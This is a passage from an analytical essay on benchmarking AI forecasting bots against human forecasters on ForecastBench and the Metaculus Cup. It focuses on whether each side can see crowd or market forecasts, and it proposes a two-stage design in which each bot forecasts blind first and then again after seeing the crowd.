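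The institute told Dominus it planned to retire the baseline leaderboard, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Without that leaderboard, ForecastBench would have no separate ranking of models that forecast market questions without seeing the market price. But the leaderboard never measured how well a bot with web access forecasts without the price, because its models had no access to news either.

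Bots do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. But the institute points out that dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and working out base rates, which suits language models. The market questions require more judgment about one-off events, but they come with a market price. Alexander's question about colds concerns a one-off event and has no market price. Metaculus's bot tournament comes closer to testing bots on questions of that kind.

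### People and bots in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots answer the same questions, about fifty each season, and appear on the same leaderboard. When Metaculus launched the series, it offered $3,500 for accuracy and $1,500 for the best comments, including ones that identified mistakes in the community prediction. With the comment prize, Metaculus paid people to publish the kind of reasoning that its bot tournament keeps private until a question closes. The accuracy prize used scores averaged over time, so entrants gained by updating their forecasts.

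Entrants can evidently see the community prediction part of the time, since Metaculus has advised them on the Cup's page to check the comments and community forecasts for "additional insights". In the earlier Quarterly Cup, Metaculus hid the community prediction for an extended period on many questions to help identify exceptional forecasters. The autumn 2026 Cup's page (Metaculus, 2026) gives no reveal time. That season the community is competing against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and the prize pool grows by $2,500 if the community prediction wins. If Llaneras can see the community prediction, he can copy it whenever he has no better forecast of his own.

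Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the Cup, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives these placings:

| Cup | Model behind the bot | Place among all entrants | Place among active entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The spring bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of active entrants, those who forecast on more than 75% of the questions. The two rankings differ because most people in the Cup answer only some of the questions. These bots may also have been at a disadvantage, because the standard prompt that Metaculus gives them leaves out the community prediction. If Metaculus used that prompt in the Cup, the bots were competing without the community prediction against people who could see it.

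Bots from specialist companies have done better. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a Preseen bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A bot called laertes led, 40 points ahead of the best human. Earlier that summer, Astral Codex Ten had reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

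These were interim standings, and luck plays a large part in the Cup. The Preseen bot that came third in spring was 40th partway through the summer. In the spring bot tournament, the winner's score varied by about 32 points from question to question, judging by the published interval. If Cup scores vary as much, luck would typically move a total over fifty questions by more than 200 points, so a 40-point lead is weak evidence of skill. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition rather than a stringent head-to-head contest.

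The Cup is a reasonable test of ordinary use, but it can't show where a bot's accuracy came from. De Neufville describes Preseen's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, original research that few people in the crowd would have done. The bot could also have read the community prediction, and its leaderboard rank reflects whatever it gained from both.

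A separate contest for people and bots at the start of 2026 removed the advantage of constant updating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, Metaculus planned to rank entrants on a single snapshot of their forecasts at 11:59 p.m. on 17 January. But an entrant can still copy the community prediction shortly before the deadline if it is visible then.

### Whether the people are blind too

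Comparing people with bots is fair only if both have similar access to the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench's superforecasters could see prices, and one described moving towards a more confident crowd. In this respect, they can be compared fairly only with bots that also received a price. In the factory example, a person who had the same knowledge as B but could also see the crowd's forecast would beat a blind B by 0.04 without being any better at forecasting.

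Under the 2024 rules, Metaculus's Pros could see each other's forecasts. This advantage could help explain why nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring 2026, even though the Pro and bot teams almost tied. If the Pros were still sharing forecasts, each could correct a mistake after seeing the other nine opinions, while the bots' mistakes cancelled out only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. The Pros may also be better individual forecasters. Metaculus could test this by collecting a private forecast from each Pro before the discussion starts.

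### Choosing a design

| What the organiser wants to know | What bots should see | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How well a bot handles questions with no crowd | No crowd forecast | Its score next to people who were also blind |
| How much it adds to a market or crowd | The same recent price for every bot | Its improvement on that price |
| How accurate it is in ordinary use | Whatever it can find | Its accuracy next to the copying score |
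| How well it judges alone and how well it uses a crowd | Nothing at first, then the price | Both scores, separately |

An organiser with only blind forecasts can still estimate what the bots would add to the crowd by combining the two afterwards. In the factory example, if the crowd and B both say 70%, they have found different reasons for optimism, and the right combined forecast is 90%. Adding their distances from 50% gives the full sighted score of 0.19. A weighted average is simpler, but it can't go above 70% here and scores 0.203 at best.

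With real bots, such estimates can show whether a large group adds anything, but they are too noisy to rank individual bots. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tested this by splitting each ForecastBench round's questions into random halves and comparing the models' rankings on the two halves. The reliability was 0.87 for Brier scores but only 0.09 for the information a model added to the price.

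The alternative is to ask each bot twice. It submits a blind forecast, which the organiser locks, then sees the crowd's forecast and submits again. Bot A would score 0.21 both times, while Bot B would score 0.23 blind and 0.19 after seeing the crowd, so readers could choose whichever bot suited their purpose. Metaculus could do this on questions it shares with the Cup by opening a second window for bots just after it reveals the community prediction. The window should be short, or the second forecast will also benefit from later news.

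The extra computing cost could be small. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the leading prize winners in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question, and that winners typically made about 28 language model calls per question. Repeating all of that for 300 questions would cost a builder about $420, but reusing the research and making one more call per question would cost roughly $15. The organiser has to run a second deadline and publish two sets of scores. It also has to prevent leaks, because the first forecast isn't blind if the bot has already found the price.

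Organisers should score the two forecasts separately and count both towards the prizes. If they rewarded the improvement from the first to the second, a bot could inflate it by answering 50% the first time. If only the second forecast counted, builders would have little reason to work on the first.

The first answer may also anchor the second. A bot that has just argued for 50% at length may not move far enough when it sees the crowd at 80%. This risk is plausible because Alur and colleagues list over-anchoring to an incorrect base rate among the reasons their agents' single forecasts were unstable. Suppose 80% is the best forecast given everything the bot now knows, but it stops at 70%. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.17, compared with 0.16 if it had moved to 80%, so it still gets eight ninths of the benefit. Moderate anchoring therefore reduces the average gain only slightly,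 though a difference of 0.01 on many questions could change the order of the best bots.

A builder can avoid most of this anchoring by starting a fresh run for the second forecast and giving the bot the research and the crowd's forecast but not its first answer. To check for anchoring, the organiser could show the crowd's forecast from the start on a random set of questions and compare the results with second forecasts on the rest. People can't forget their first answer, so a human panel would need a different check, such as showing the crowd's forecast to a random half of the panel immediately and to the other half only after they had forecast blind.
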